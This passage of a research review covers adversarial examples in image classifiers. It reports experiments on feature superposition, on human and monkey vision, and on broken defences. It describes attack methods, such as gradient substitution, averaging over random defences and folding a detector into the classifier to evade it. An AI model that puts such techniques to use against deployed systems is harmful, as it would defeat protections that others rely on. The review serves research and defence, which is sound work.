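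These experiments can't establish how much each weakness contributes to the vulnerability of networks in general. At 8/255, bugs made up 0.2% of successful attacks on the standard CIFAR-10 network but 10.3% on the SVHN one. The share also depends on the cut-off, and on CIFAR-10 at 1/255 it falls from 64.3% to 23.1% if only scores below 0.01 count as bugs. Crawford and colleagues accept that bugs and features probably lie on a continuous spectrum, and that their measure may fail where separate training runs give very different networks.

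A pattern that predicts labels within one dataset may also be an accident of how someone collected the pictures. Ilyas and colleagues partly addressed this possibility by testing their networks on CIFAR-10.1, a newer test set that differs somewhat from the original. The networks trained with random and fixed target labels got 55% and 44% right, so the patterns weren't peculiar to the original test photographs. None of these experiments tested whether the patterns would still predict labels in images from a different camera or hospital, and none used a language model or a network trained on billions of images.

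All of these experiments also infer what a network has learned mainly from its outputs. If a network stores more features than its layers have dimensions, which researchers call superposition, a small perturbation might fool it because the features overlap. If the features overlap in similar ways across separately trained networks, the ensemble measure would count this vulnerability as a feature of the data.

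## Experiments on how networks store features

Researchers have to look inside a network to find out whether overlapping features cause adversarial examples. A layer with $d$ units turns each input into a vector of $d$ numbers, called activations. Researchers in this area usually assume that each thing the network has learned to detect, such as fur or a wheel, corresponds to one direction in the $d$-dimensional space of these vectors. They call that direction a feature, whereas Ilyas and colleagues used the word for any function that turns an image into a number.

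In a layer with $d$ activations, at most $d$ directions can all be at right angles to one another. If the layer stores more than $d$ features, some of them must overlap, which is called superposition. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, point out that this is common. ResNet-18, a widely used image classifier, computes scores for 1,000 classes from 512 activations, and the language model Llama 3 8B computes scores for more than 128,000 pieces of text from 4,096. The overlap usually does little harm, because most features are absent from any one input.

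### How overlap helps an attacker

Let $v_i$ be the direction of feature $i$, with length 1, and let $a_i$ be how strongly the feature is present. The layer's vector is the sum of all the $a_i v_i$. To read feature $j$, the next layer measures how far this vector extends along $v_j$, which gives

$$v_j^\top h = a_j + \sum_{i\neq j} a_i\,(v_j^\top v_i)$$

The first term is the feature's own activation. The second is interference, the contribution of every other active feature that overlaps with it.

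Suppose a feature for whiskers stays off until its reading exceeds 0.5, and 50 other features each overlap with it by 0.1. A natural picture might contain two of these other features at a full strength of 1.0 each, which adds 0.2 to the reading and leaves the whiskers feature off. An attacker who activates all 50 at 0.15 adds 50 × 0.15 × 0.1 = 0.75 and switches the whiskers feature on. Yet the attacker's change is smaller, with a length of $0.15\sqrt{50} = 1.06$ compared with $\sqrt{2} = 1.41$ for the two natural features.

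The arithmetic is the same as Goodfellow and colleagues', with features in place of pixels. If $n$ features each overlap with the target by 0.1, an attack of length $L$ raises the target by $0.1L\sqrt{n}$, so the attack gets stronger as the layer gets more crowded. This attack through interference raises the whiskers feature without adding whiskers to the picture. The attacker could also raise the feature directly, with a change of only a little over 0.5, but that would add whiskers, and a person might then classify the picture as the network does.

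### Toy models with adjustable overlap

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) proposed this mechanism in *Toy Models of Superposition* after studying networks small enough to inspect completely. They calculated the best attacks from the weights and limited each perturbation to a tenth of the average input's length. Vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, according to the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026). *Toy Models of Superposition* lists the link to adversarial examples, qualified by "perhaps", among the findings likely to hold in real networks.

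Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the link in both directions. Their toy network compresses 100 features into 20 hidden units through $h = Wx$ and is trained to reconstruct all 100 as $\mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h + b)$. A negative bias $b$ works like the threshold in the whiskers example. They trained 30 networks and varied how often each feature was present, from always to one time in ten. Rarer features interfere with each other less often, so the networks stored more of them in the 20 units. Because each stored feature has a length of about 1, the sum of the squared weights in $W$ is roughly the number of stored features, and dividing it by 20 gives features per dimension.

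Vulnerability rose with features per dimension, with a correlation of about 0.99 when Gorton and Lewis used the same kind of attack as Elhage and colleagues. It dipped once, where the features formed pairs pointing in opposite directions, so the pattern of overlap matters as well as the amount.

For the reverse test, the researchers adversarially trained new networks on an equal mix of clean and attacked inputs. These networks stored fewer features per dimension than ordinary ones trained on equally rare features. In the pair they examined closely, the ordinary network had about twice as much average interference as the adversarially trained one.

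In the first test, Gorton and Lewis changed the amount of superposition by changing the data, so the change in data could itself have affected robustness. They reasonably reply that rarer features should, if anything, make a network look more robust, since fewer of its units are active and able to pass an attack on. But the adversarially trained networks were often more robust than their amount of superposition would predict, so the number of features per dimension can't be the whole explanation even here.

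### The test on ResNet18

Nobody has a complete list of a real network's features or a way to control how much they overlap. For ResNet18, Gorton and Lewis could therefore test only whether robustness changes superposition, and they had to measure it indirectly. They trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of networks that had been adversarially trained on ImageNet with $\ell_2$ budgets of 0, 1, 3 and 5. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. With the same number of directions allowed per input, the reconstruction was more accurate for the more robust networks. They took this as a sign of less superposition, because a layer with more overlapping features should be harder to reconstruct from a few directions.

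They said they had no hypothesis for what else could lower the error. One possible explanation is that robust networks ignore fine detail, so their activations may vary in fewer ways and be easier to reconstruct, however much the features overlap. Shi and colleagues also consider this measure too vulnerable to untested confounds to establish a link with the number of features or how much they interfere.

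In a second measurement, taken in the network's last stage, clean images activated 126 dictionary directions on average, and images attacked with PGD activated 351. This is consistent with an attack that works by activating many features slightly. But images attacked with FGSM, which also fools most undefended networks, activated only 128, so the evidence is ambiguous.

### A classifier with known features

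In their main experiments, Stevinson and colleagues studied the last layer, where the weights give the direction for each class, so they didn't need autoencoders. In their first, artificial task, each input is a list of numbers between 0 and 1, most of them zero. The numbers count as evidence for $k$ classes, and the right answer is the class with the largest total. The network compresses the list into $m$ activations and computes $k$ scores from them. Because the numbers determine the right answer, the researchers could check that an attack had fooled the network without changing that answer.

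Let $W_e$ be the matrix that compresses the input, and $w_c$ the direction for class $c$. Among all perturbations of a given $\ell_2$ length, the one that most raises the score of a target class $t$ over that of the source class $s$ is

$$\delta \propto W_e^\top (w_t - w_s)$$

In the trained networks, the evidence for each class enters along roughly the same direction that the network uses to compute that class's score. The attack therefore changes the evidence for class $c$ in proportion to $w_c^\top(w_t - w_s)$. For example, suppose that in two dimensions the source direction $w_s$ is (1, 0) and the target direction $w_t$ is (0, 1). If a third class has direction (0.71, 0.71), the product is zero and the attack doesn't change its evidence. If its direction is (0.71, −0.71), the product is −1.41, compared with −1 for the source and +1 for the target. The best attack then changes the evidence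 for this unrelated class the most, which might look like noise to someone who doesn't know the directions.

PGD does not use this formula, but it found perturbations close to the predicted optimum, with cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97. A similarity of 1 means the same direction, and random directions have a similarity of about 0. But the formula holds for any linear network, whether or not its features overlap, so, as Shi and colleagues note, it doesn't by itself show that superposition causes the vulnerability.

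Removing the overlap gives better evidence. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, it learned directions at right angles, and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded. In such a network, any change that flips the answer also changes which class has the most evidence. Stevinson and colleagues then varied the crowding and measured robust accuracy at a budget of 0.2:

| Dimensions | 1 class per dimension | 2 per dimension | 3 per dimension | 4 per dimension |
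|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| 5 | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

With one class per dimension, robust accuracy is still below 100%, presumably because the network's ordinary mistakes also lower it. Ten classes in five dimensions gave 87.2%, while eight classes in two dimensions gave 11.1%, so the fall along each row isn't simply due to having more classes to confuse.

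The same task suggests why attacks transfer between networks. If one network's directions are a rotated copy of another's, their overlaps are the same, so the same change to the input is the best attack on both. Stevinson and colleagues controlled how similar the networks became by changing which inputs tended to be active together. With independent inputs, separately trained networks arranged their classes differently, and 5% of attacks transferred. When the inputs were active in pairs, 33% transferred. When every class tended to be active with its neighbours in a fixed circle, the networks learned nearly the same arrangement, and 98% transferred.

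### Vision transformers

They next tested vision transformers, which process a picture as a sequence of small patches. They trained these on CIFAR-10 and three other image sets, with a narrow layer of $m$ units just before the class scores. For each successful attack, they compared two lists. The first gives the overlap of each class direction with $w_t - w_s$, calculated from the last layer alone, and the second estimates how far the change in the pixels pushes each class's score. They left out the source and target classes, which would agree automatically.

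The lists often matched. An attack that changed the classification from "truck" to "car" also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship", as expected from the overlaps. The table gives results for CIFAR-10 at an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 2/255. Overlap is the average absolute cosine similarity between two class directions.

| Units in the narrow layer | Overlap | Correlation between the lists | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
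|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 57.6% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.81 | 78.2% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.59 | 87.5% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 89.1% | 13.8% |

Stevinson and colleagues found the same trend in correlation on the other image sets and in two other network designs. With 100 classes, the correlations were weaker and fell from 0.61 to 0.34 as the layer widened from 20 to 100 units.

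Part of the correlation follows from how the lists are defined. Every class score is the product of $w_c$ and the narrow layer's activations, so each list comes from multiplying the same class directions by a single vector. The lists agree whenever the attack shifts the activations roughly along $w_t - w_s$, as an efficient attack would. With only two units, the activations can shift in few other directions. If the class directions were spread evenly around a circle, a random shift that favoured the target over the source would give a correlation of about 0.6 on average. The measured 0.89 is clearly higher, but much of the drop from 0.89 to 0.16 may come from the extra dimensions.

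The last column is a bigger problem for the claim that overlap causes the vulnerability. Removing the overlap in the artificial task removed the attacks, but here the overlap fell by four fifths and robust accuracy hardly changed. The attack reversed about 80% of the network's correct answers with two units and about 85% with ten. Stevinson and colleagues use these figures to argue that vulnerability isn't just a result of low capacity, since accuracy on blurred and noisy pictures rose from 50.2% to 77.2% as the layer widened. That is a fair inference, but the figures also suggest that overlap in the last layer isn't what makes these networks easy to fool. Overlap in earlier layers might be, but the comparison doesn't measure it.

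Stevinson and colleagues also trained transformers with no narrow layer, and instead increased weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights that leads a network to use fewer of its available dimensions. As the penalty rose from 0.1 to 2.0, the number of dimensions needed to capture 95% of the variation in the activations fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. They warn that ordinary regularisation may therefore create vulnerabilities by accident. That is possible, but they report only the correlation for these networks, not their robust accuracy, so the experiment doesn't show that stronger weight decay made the networks easier to fool.

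Stevinson and colleagues' comparison of separate training runs suggests that Crawford and colleagues' ensemble measure may count some of this overlap as a feature of the data. On CIFAR-10, transformers trained from different random starting weights developed very similar patterns of overlap, with correlations of 0.80 to 0.99. But when the researchers started from a network already trained on 14 million images, it reached almost perfect accuracy on CIFAR-10, and the arrangement of the classes varied randomly between runs.

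### Robust networks with more features

If superposition causes vulnerability, adversarial training should reduce it. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, tested this prediction and found that it often fails. They also used sparse autoencoders, but they counted features instead of measuring reconstruction error. For each direction in the dictionary they calculated its share $p_i$ of the total activation over many inputs, and then

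$$F = e^{H(p)}, \qquad H(p) = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

$H$ is the entropy of the shares, and $F$ is the effective number of features. Four directions with equal shares give $F = 4$. If one has 97% of the activation and the others have 1% each, $F$ is about 1.2. Dividing $F$ by the number of units in the layer gives the amount of superposition.

Adversarial training increased the effective number of features on two-class tasks, by up to double, but typically reduced it on ten-class tasks, by up to 60%. Wide networks tended to gain features and narrow ones to lose them. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the early layers lost up to half their features, while the number in the deepest layers grew up to fourfold. Bereska and colleagues suggest that a network with spare capacity becomes robust by adding protective features, while one without it has to drop some features.

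This account could fit the ResNet18 result from Gorton and Lewis, whose networks had to separate 1,000 classes and may have had little room. But both results depend on autoencoders. Bereska and colleagues acknowledge that different training runs can give different counts for the same network, and that an autoencoder can produce features the network doesn't use. Their $F$ also measures how widely activity is spread over the dictionary, not how much the directions overlap, so a rise in $F$ is only indirect evidence of more interference. Shi and colleagues reviewed all these experiments in September 2026 and concluded that controlled examples link shared directions to vulnerability, but that it is still unknown how common the mechanism is in deep networks and whether they can be vulnerable without it.

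### Superposition and non-robust features

Stevinson and colleagues claim that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, not that it is necessary. Goodfellow and colleagues' linear classifier of 3s and 7s confirms that it isn't. The classifier has one score and no hidden layer, so it can't store features in superposition, yet attacks fooled it almost every time.

Gorton and Lewis's title presents superposition as a rival to earlier explanations, and they say it could also account for the relabelled-image experiment. In their view, the perturbations contain useful features that happen to interfere with the target class. This can't be the full explanation, because features that only interfere with "cat", such as faint traces of brickwork or car grilles, wouldn't have enabled the second network to do well on clean photographs, as it did. The perturbations must also have contained something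 that real cats have.

The formula for the best attack allows for this, since the attack usually raises the evidence for the target class as well as for the classes that overlap with it. But evidence that really predicts "cat", and that a small perturbation can insert, is what Ilyas and colleagues meant by a non-robust feature. The two accounts are therefore compatible, since one concerns which patterns in the data predict the label and the other concerns how a network stores them. Stevinson and colleagues propose that the same feature could be robust if the network stores it at right angles to the directions that decide the answer, and fragile if it overlaps with them. Superposition might also produce both of Crawford and colleagues' categories, with overlap shared across networks behaving like a feature of the data and accidental overlap in one network behaving like a bug.

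The most promising result for the safety argument is the formula, which predicts an attack from a network's weights. So far it does this reliably only where researchers know the features. Making networks larger wouldn't necessarily remove the overlap between features, because Stevinson and colleagues expect larger models to fill the extra room with more features.

Bereska and colleagues propose testing this more directly by building networks whose design limits superposition and measuring their robustness. If such a network became robust and stayed just as accurate, superposition would look like a flaw that designers can remove. Gorton and Lewis expect a trade-off between robustness and accuracy if superposition is the primary cause, because superposition lets a network do the work of a much larger one. In that case, a network could not store so many features in so few dimensions without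 some vulnerability.

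## Comparisons of networks with human and animal vision

According to the diagnostic version of the safety argument, people and networks use different patterns to judge pictures. If so, a perturbation that fools a network should not affect human judgement, and experimenters can test whether it does.

Comparisons could show that people share some of the networks' sensitivity, so that a perturbation made for a network nudges people towards the same wrong answer. The difference might be one of degree, with people misled only by larger versions of the same changes, or one of kind, with networks relying on patterns that don't affect people at all. Finding a little shared sensitivity wouldn't settle whether the remaining difference is one of degree or of kind.

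### Pictures shown for a fraction of a second

Nobody can compute a gradient through a human brain, so Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) relied on transfer from networks to people in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*. They built each perturbation to fool ten networks at once, and blurred the networks' input away from the centre, as the eye does. The $\ell_\infty$ budget was 32/255, four times the usual size and large enough to notice on the screen. The 38 participants saw each picture for 63 to 71 milliseconds, followed by a flickering pattern that cut short further processing, and pressed one of two buttons to classify it. Depending on the session, the choice was between cat and dog, spider and snake, or broccoli and cabbage.

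People made more mistakes on attacked pictures than on clean ones. Any visible change might have this effect, so Elsayed and colleagues also tested the same perturbations flipped upside down, which hardly affected networks. Most people still did worse with the perturbation the right way up (22 of 35 for cats and dogs, 16 of 24 for spiders and snakes, and 23 of 32 for vegetables). *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports what looks like the same experiment, with the same group sizes. It gives error rates 4 to 9 percentage points higher than with the flipped perturbation, a difference of about two thirds of a standard deviation.

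Part of this rise may come from perturbations that hide a detail people use to identify the animal, such as the outline of an ear. When Veerabadran and colleagues gave 50 people unlimited time to tell cats from dogs, the participants still misclassified 13.5% of the attacked images and 8.9% of the control images.

Another condition in the 2018 experiment avoids this problem. Elsayed and colleagues took a picture of neither a cat nor a dog, such as an aeroplane, perturbed it towards one of those classes with a slightly larger budget, and made participants choose between the two. Hiding parts of an aeroplane would give them no reason to prefer "dog" to "cat", yet they chose the target class more than half the time for all three pairs of classes tested. The effect was clear only when participants answered quickly.

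People generally weren't fooled when they had no time limit. Elsayed and colleagues suggest that the brain's feedback connections, which the networks lacked, may correct the error given enough time. But they accept that people may instead remain vulnerable to perturbations that these networks can't be used to find.

### Forced choices with unlimited time

Veerabadran and colleagues then removed the time limit and shrank the budget to between 2/255 and 16/255. In three experiments with about 390 people each, they showed two altered copies of one picture side by side and asked which looked more like, say, a cat. The copies differed only in their perturbations:

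- In one experiment, both copies showed a cat, and one was perturbed to look more like a cat to networks and the other less. People favoured the first by 3 to 5 percentage points over chance.
- In another, the picture showed something else. One copy carried a perturbation towards "cat" and the other carried the same perturbation flipped left to right. The lean was 5 to 7 points.
- In the last, one copy was perturbed towards one wrong class and the other towards a different wrong class. The lean was again 5 to 7 points.

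The last design is the most convincing because people gave different answers about the same two pictures depending on which class they were asked about. A general preference for the sharper or less distorted copy can't explain that difference. Even with perturbations limited to 2/255, people chose the copy that the attack favoured 52% of the time, a small but statistically reliable effect. A network not used to make the perturbations chose it 85.3% of the time.

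It is very hard to tell from a figure of 52% what anyone saw. It would arise if the perturbation decided 4% of the answers and people guessed the rest. It would also arise if the perturbation shifted every comparison by one-twentieth of the random variation in a person's judgement, without anyone ever seeing a cat. A forced choice can't distinguish these cases, because people press the same button whether they lean slightly towards an answer or are sure of it. People made relatively few errors when they classified single pictures, even at 16/255, so a slight effect on every comparison seems more likely. Someone who confidently misperceived the picture would call it a cat without being offered the word, even with plenty of time to look.

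The choice of answers offered to participants can also create agreement between people and machines. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, found that people could anticipate the labels that machines give to a wide range of fooling images, from television static to photographs of 3D objects. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, replied that people were making educated guesses from superficial features such as colour. For example, people shown an orange blur will pick the only label that names an orange thing. Agreement fell to near chance when Dujmović and colleagues controlled the answer options and the selection of images. Many of these images were nothing like slightly perturbed photographs, though, so the reply doesn't explain away the results with paired pictures.

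### Neurons in a monkey's visual cortex

Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust*, ran adversarial attacks on brain cells. They recorded from 21 sites in a monkey's inferior temporal (IT) cortex, the last stage of the brain pathway that recognises objects. They fitted an adversarially trained network to predict how strongly each site would fire, used PGD on the network to generate pictures, showed the monkey each picture for 100 milliseconds, and refitted the network to the new recordings. They repeated this over six days, and the attacks kept improving.

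To compare neurons with units in a network, they measured the largest change in response that a perturbation could cause, relative to the site's normal variation:

$$\tilde s_i(\varepsilon)=\frac{1}{\sigma_i}\,\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_2\le\varepsilon}\big|r_i(x)-r_i(x+\delta)\big|\Big]$$

Here $r_i(x)$ is the response of site $i$ to picture $x$, and $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of its responses to unaltered pictures. By this measure the neurons were about a tenth as sensitive as units in an ordinary ResNet-50, but slightly more sensitive than units in adversarially trained networks. The neurons' measured sensitivity is a lower bound, because the attacker had only an approximate model of them but full access to the networks.

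Neuroscientists have long described what some neurons do by the categories they respond to most. On average, an $\ell_2$ change of about 4 to a picture from a neural site's least preferred category was enough to make the site respond as strongly as to one from its most preferred category. With changes of up to 10, the altered pictures produced much stronger responses than the sites' preferred natural images, usually without coming to resemble those images.

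People can't see the smallest of these changes, though the neurons responded to them. When Guo and colleagues asked 50 people whether two pictures were identical, their answers were right 51% of the time for perturbations of length 1, and guessing would give 50%. Guo and colleagues suggest that either primate perception is less robust than it seems or some later process in the brain corrects the errors. Each perturbation also targeted a single site, while recognising an animal presumably draws on many. So the experiment shows that vision as a whole need not be fragile just because single sites are, but it doesn't measure how fragile vision as a whole is.

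### Changes designed with robust networks

In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) showed pictures to 119 people recruited online and offered nine kinds of animal as answers. Each picture appeared for 200 milliseconds, with no pattern shown afterwards. The perturbations had an $\ell_2$ length of up to 30, a level at which random noise doesn't stop people recognising objects. Two typical ImageNet photographs are about 130 apart by the same measure.

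Perturbations made with an ordinary ResNet-50 had almost no effect on people at any size tested, but those made with an adversarially trained ResNet-50 had a large effect. At the largest size, about 90% of answers no longer named the original animal. When the attack targeted a particular animal, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with about 11% for guessing. Viewing times between 100 and 800 milliseconds made little difference, so brief exposure alone doesn't explain the effect.

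This is much closer to a misperception than a 52% lean is. The attack would still have decided 55% of the answers if everyone it didn't sway had guessed at random. But people had to pick one of nine animals and couldn't answer that the picture looked like a mess.

These people may not have been wrong. If most people now see a frog, perhaps the picture has become one of a frog and no longer counts as an adversarial example. Guo and colleagues cite earlier work showing that, with an $\ell_2$ budget above 20, an attacker can change what people see by pasting in a small object. They make this objection to the 2018 experiment, whose budget they convert to 48.7, but it applies equally to Gaziv and colleagues' budget of 30. Gaziv and colleagues compared their method with blending in a real picture of the target animal and found that blending had no effect at these budgets. But blending spreads the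 change over the whole picture, so it is a weaker test than pasting. Their best evidence is at lower budgets, where people began choosing the target more than 10% of the time at a budget of only 9.

The size of the gap between people and machines therefore depends on the machine. Disrupting people as much as the adversarially trained network took a change about twice as large, which looks like a difference of degree. A difference of kind fits ordinary networks better, because they can fail at a perturbation length far below 1, and enlarging their perturbations to 30 still doesn't fool people. The small biases in people's choices that Elsayed and Veerabadran found are compatible with this, because both studies attacked many networks at once. That probably filters out the quirks of any single network and leaves patterns in the pictures themselves, including some non-robust features that people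 may respond to faintly.

### Shape and texture

One proposal for what ordinary networks do differently is that they look at surfaces where people look at outlines. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested this with pictures that combine the shape of one thing with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. They showed each picture for 300 milliseconds, offered 16 categories, and calculated

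$$\text{shape bias}=\frac{n_{\text{shape}}}{n_{\text{shape}}+n_{\text{texture}}}$$

where $n_{\text{shape}}$ and $n_{\text{texture}}$ count the answers that matched the shape and the texture. People scored 95.9%. Four convolutional networks scored between 17% and 43%, with ResNet-50 at 22%.

The preference depends on the training data, not only on the network's design. Geirhos and colleagues repainted the ImageNet training pictures in the styles of random paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the label, and a ResNet-50 trained on them scored 81%. A much larger model, the 22-billion-parameter vision transformer ViT-22B, later reached 87%, still below the human score. Its training data and design also differed from ResNet-50's, so size alone may not explain the higher score.

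More recent work has cast doubt on the test. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) points out that the texture takes up more of the picture because it covers the background as well as the object, and that people answered by clicking on silhouette icons. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Fel and colleagues, 2025) reports that masking the background texture raised ordinary networks' scores about as much as training on repainted pictures did. A higher score may therefore mean only that there was less texture to follow.

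Burgert and colleagues removed one kind of information from pictures at a time. They cut the pictures into a grid and shuffled the pieces to destroy shape, smoothed away texture, or removed colour. Twenty people saw the altered pictures for 200 milliseconds each. The table gives the share of original accuracy that remained.

| | Shuffled, 3 × 3 grid | Shuffled, 6 × 6 grid | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
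|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| ConvNeXtV2, a newer convolutional network | 95% | 65% | 93% | 97% |
| CLIP, a transformer trained on captioned pictures | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

A network that relied mainly on texture should have done well on shuffled pictures, because shuffling leaves the texture in each piece intact. The basic ResNet-50 did very badly, so it evidently needed small-scale shapes such as eyes and wheels. CLIP, which learns to match pictures with their captions, had results very close to people's. But modern training often includes cutting up or masking pictures, so some of the improvement may come from training on pictures similar to those in the test.

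Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, also object to the arithmetic, because a model that recognises 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same shape bias as one that recognises 80% and 20%. In their study of 88 people, participants often disagreed about which texture a mixed picture contained. Their replacement test uses separate pictures for shape and texture, and scores how high the model ranks the right label among all its labels (1 for first place, 1/2 for second, 1/100 for hundredth). A standard ResNet-50 had a 77% preference for texture on the old test and almost no preference, at 49%, on the new one. All the versions they tried of OpenCLIP (an open reproduction of CLIP) and DINOv2 (which learns from pictures without labels) preferred shape.

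Training with language seems to help on other tests too. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports that an image model relies markedly more on shape when language guides its training. Enormous datasets may not be necessary, since *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) claims a similar result from training modelled on human visual development, using at most about 1.5 million pictures.

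There is some evidence that networks' adversarial errors become more like people's as the networks rely more on shape. Veerabadran and colleagues asked people whether a perturbation made with a transformer or one made with a convolutional network looked more like the target class. People chose the transformer's 60 to 63% of the time. The transformer had a slightly higher shape bias (47% against 42%), and its perturbations followed the edges of objects more closely.

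Adversarial training complicates this account. Perturbations generated from adversarially trained networks affect people most, but on Kim and colleagues' test the training didn't change the networks' preference for shape. The older test shows a large shift towards shape for the same networks. Kim and colleagues treat this shift as evidence against the older test, partly because they had assumed that adversarial training shouldn't affect the preference, so the disagreement remains open. If their test is right, a network can come to respond to small changes more like people do without relying more on shape.

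Shape is not always the right cue to rely on. Burgert and colleagues found that networks trained on medical images depended more on colour, and those trained on aerial and satellite images more on texture, probably because these cues matter for the tasks. They compared networks with people only on everyday objects and animals, as did the other human experiments described here. Agreement on those images is weak evidence about whether a diagnostic network and a radiologist use the same patterns in a scan.

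## The test record of defences and of larger models

Adversarially trained networks produce the perturbations that affect people most. Adversarial training is also one of the few defences that still worked as claimed when skilled attackers tried to break them. Most other published defences failed, often because they hid a network's errors from one attack without removing them.

### How a defence can hide its errors

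PGD moves each colour value in the direction its gradient indicates, so it needs gradients that aren't zero. Suppose a developer adds a step that rounds every colour value to the nearest tenth before the network receives it. A tiny change to a value of 0.33 leaves the rounded value at 0.3, so the network's output doesn't change and the gradient is zero. The same is true of nearly every other value, so PGD makes no progress and the network looks robust.

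But the errors are still there. A change of 8/255, or 0.031, carries the value of 0.33 past the boundary at 0.35, and the network receives 0.4 instead of 0.3. If the values in a photograph are spread evenly, such a change carries about 31% of them across a boundary, and each of those jumps by a full 0.1. The average change that reaches the network is 0.31 × 0.1 = 0.031, the same as without rounding. The attacker only needs to know which way to push each value, and can find out by computing the gradient as if the rounding step weren't there. (MNIST digits are an exception, as Schmidt and colleagues found.)

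*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) called this problem obfuscated gradients and described three causes. Steps such as rounding destroy the gradient or make it wrong. Random choices inside a defence give the attacker a gradient that fits one random draw but not the next. Long chains of repeated computation make the gradient extremely small or extremely large.

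They also found ways around all three. Against rounding, the attacker runs the real defence to get its output, but substitutes a smooth approximation of the awkward step when computing the gradient. Against randomness, the attacker averages the gradient over several draws:

$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_r\big[f_r(x)\big]\approx\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\nabla_x f_{r_i}(x)$$

Here $r$ denotes the defence's random choices, and $r_1,\dots,r_n$ are $n$ separate draws of $r$. The attacker can counter long chains by using a smooth approximation again or by rewriting the problem in variables that avoid the chain.

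### Three rounds of broken defences

By 2017 most attempts to make networks classify adversarial examples correctly had failed, so some researchers tried to detect and reject them instead. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors from seven papers. Six did much worse than their designers had believed, even against an attacker who didn't know a detector was in use. All ten failed against an attacker who knew everything about the detector. Five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets.

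One of the detectors was a second network that gave each picture a score, positive if it looked adversarial and negative if it looked natural. On MNIST it caught 98% of the adversarial examples that Carlini and Wagner made without taking it into account. They then merged the two networks into a single classifier with an extra class for "adversarial". Writing $Z_i$ for the original network's score for digit $i$ and $D$ for the detector's score, they gave the extra class a score of

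$$(D+1)\,\max_i Z_i$$

Assuming the highest digit score is positive, the "adversarial" score exceeds it when $D$ is positive, so the merged classifier outputs "adversarial". When $D$ is negative, it outputs the best-scoring digit. An attack that makes the merged classifier output "7" has therefore fooled both the original network and the detector. A standard attack on the merged classifier succeeded every time, with perturbations only about 10% longer than those that fooled the unprotected network. On CIFAR-10 this approach performed poorly even without an adaptive attack, because catching 70% of adversarial examples meant also flagging 40% of natural pictures.

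Athalye and colleagues tested nine defences from a single conference, ICLR 2018, all of which claimed white-box robustness without a proof. They found that seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and they broke six of these completely and one partly. The table gives some of the results. The attacks kept perturbations within about 8/255 in $\ell_\infty$, except against the input transformations, whose designers measured perturbations by their root-mean-square size.

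| Defence | Data | Cause of the bad gradient | Robust accuracy claimed | After the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | Abrupt steps | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | Abrupt steps | 80% | 30% |
| Input transformations | ImageNet | Abrupt steps and randomness | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | Randomness | 32.8% | 0% |
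| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | Long computation | 46% | 9% |

Thermometer encoding replaces each colour value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes six ones followed by four zeros. Its designers wanted to break up the near-linear behaviour that Goodfellow and colleagues had blamed for adversarial examples, but the encoding mainly disrupted the gradient. Adversarial training alone gave 47% accuracy under attack on the same data, so adding the encoding made the network less robust. The designers had trained the network against a weak attack that suited the encoding, so it had never learned to resist a strong one.

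The designers of random resizing considered an attack that averaged over many more random choices, but dismissed it as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues ran an attack of this kind, and it fooled the network every time.

The two defences that Athalye and colleagues couldn't weaken were the PGD training of Mądry and colleagues and a variant of adversarial training with a much lower claimed robust accuracy, about 15% at half the budget. They left out two other defences that came with proofs.

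In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues report that the share of defences tested by their designers with adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. To find out whether the better tests had produced better defences, Tramèr and colleagues attacked thirteen recent defences from three leading conferences. They reduced the accuracy of all thirteen well below the claimed levels, in most cases to that of an undefended network. They sent their results to the designers, who all accepted them except for those of one defence, who never replied.

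One of the thirteen defences kept only the largest activations in each layer and set the rest to zero, which made the output change abruptly in response to tiny changes in the image. Its designers intended this to defeat gradient attacks. Tramèr and colleagues reduced the robust accuracy of one such network to 0.16%, even though it had also been trained adversarially.

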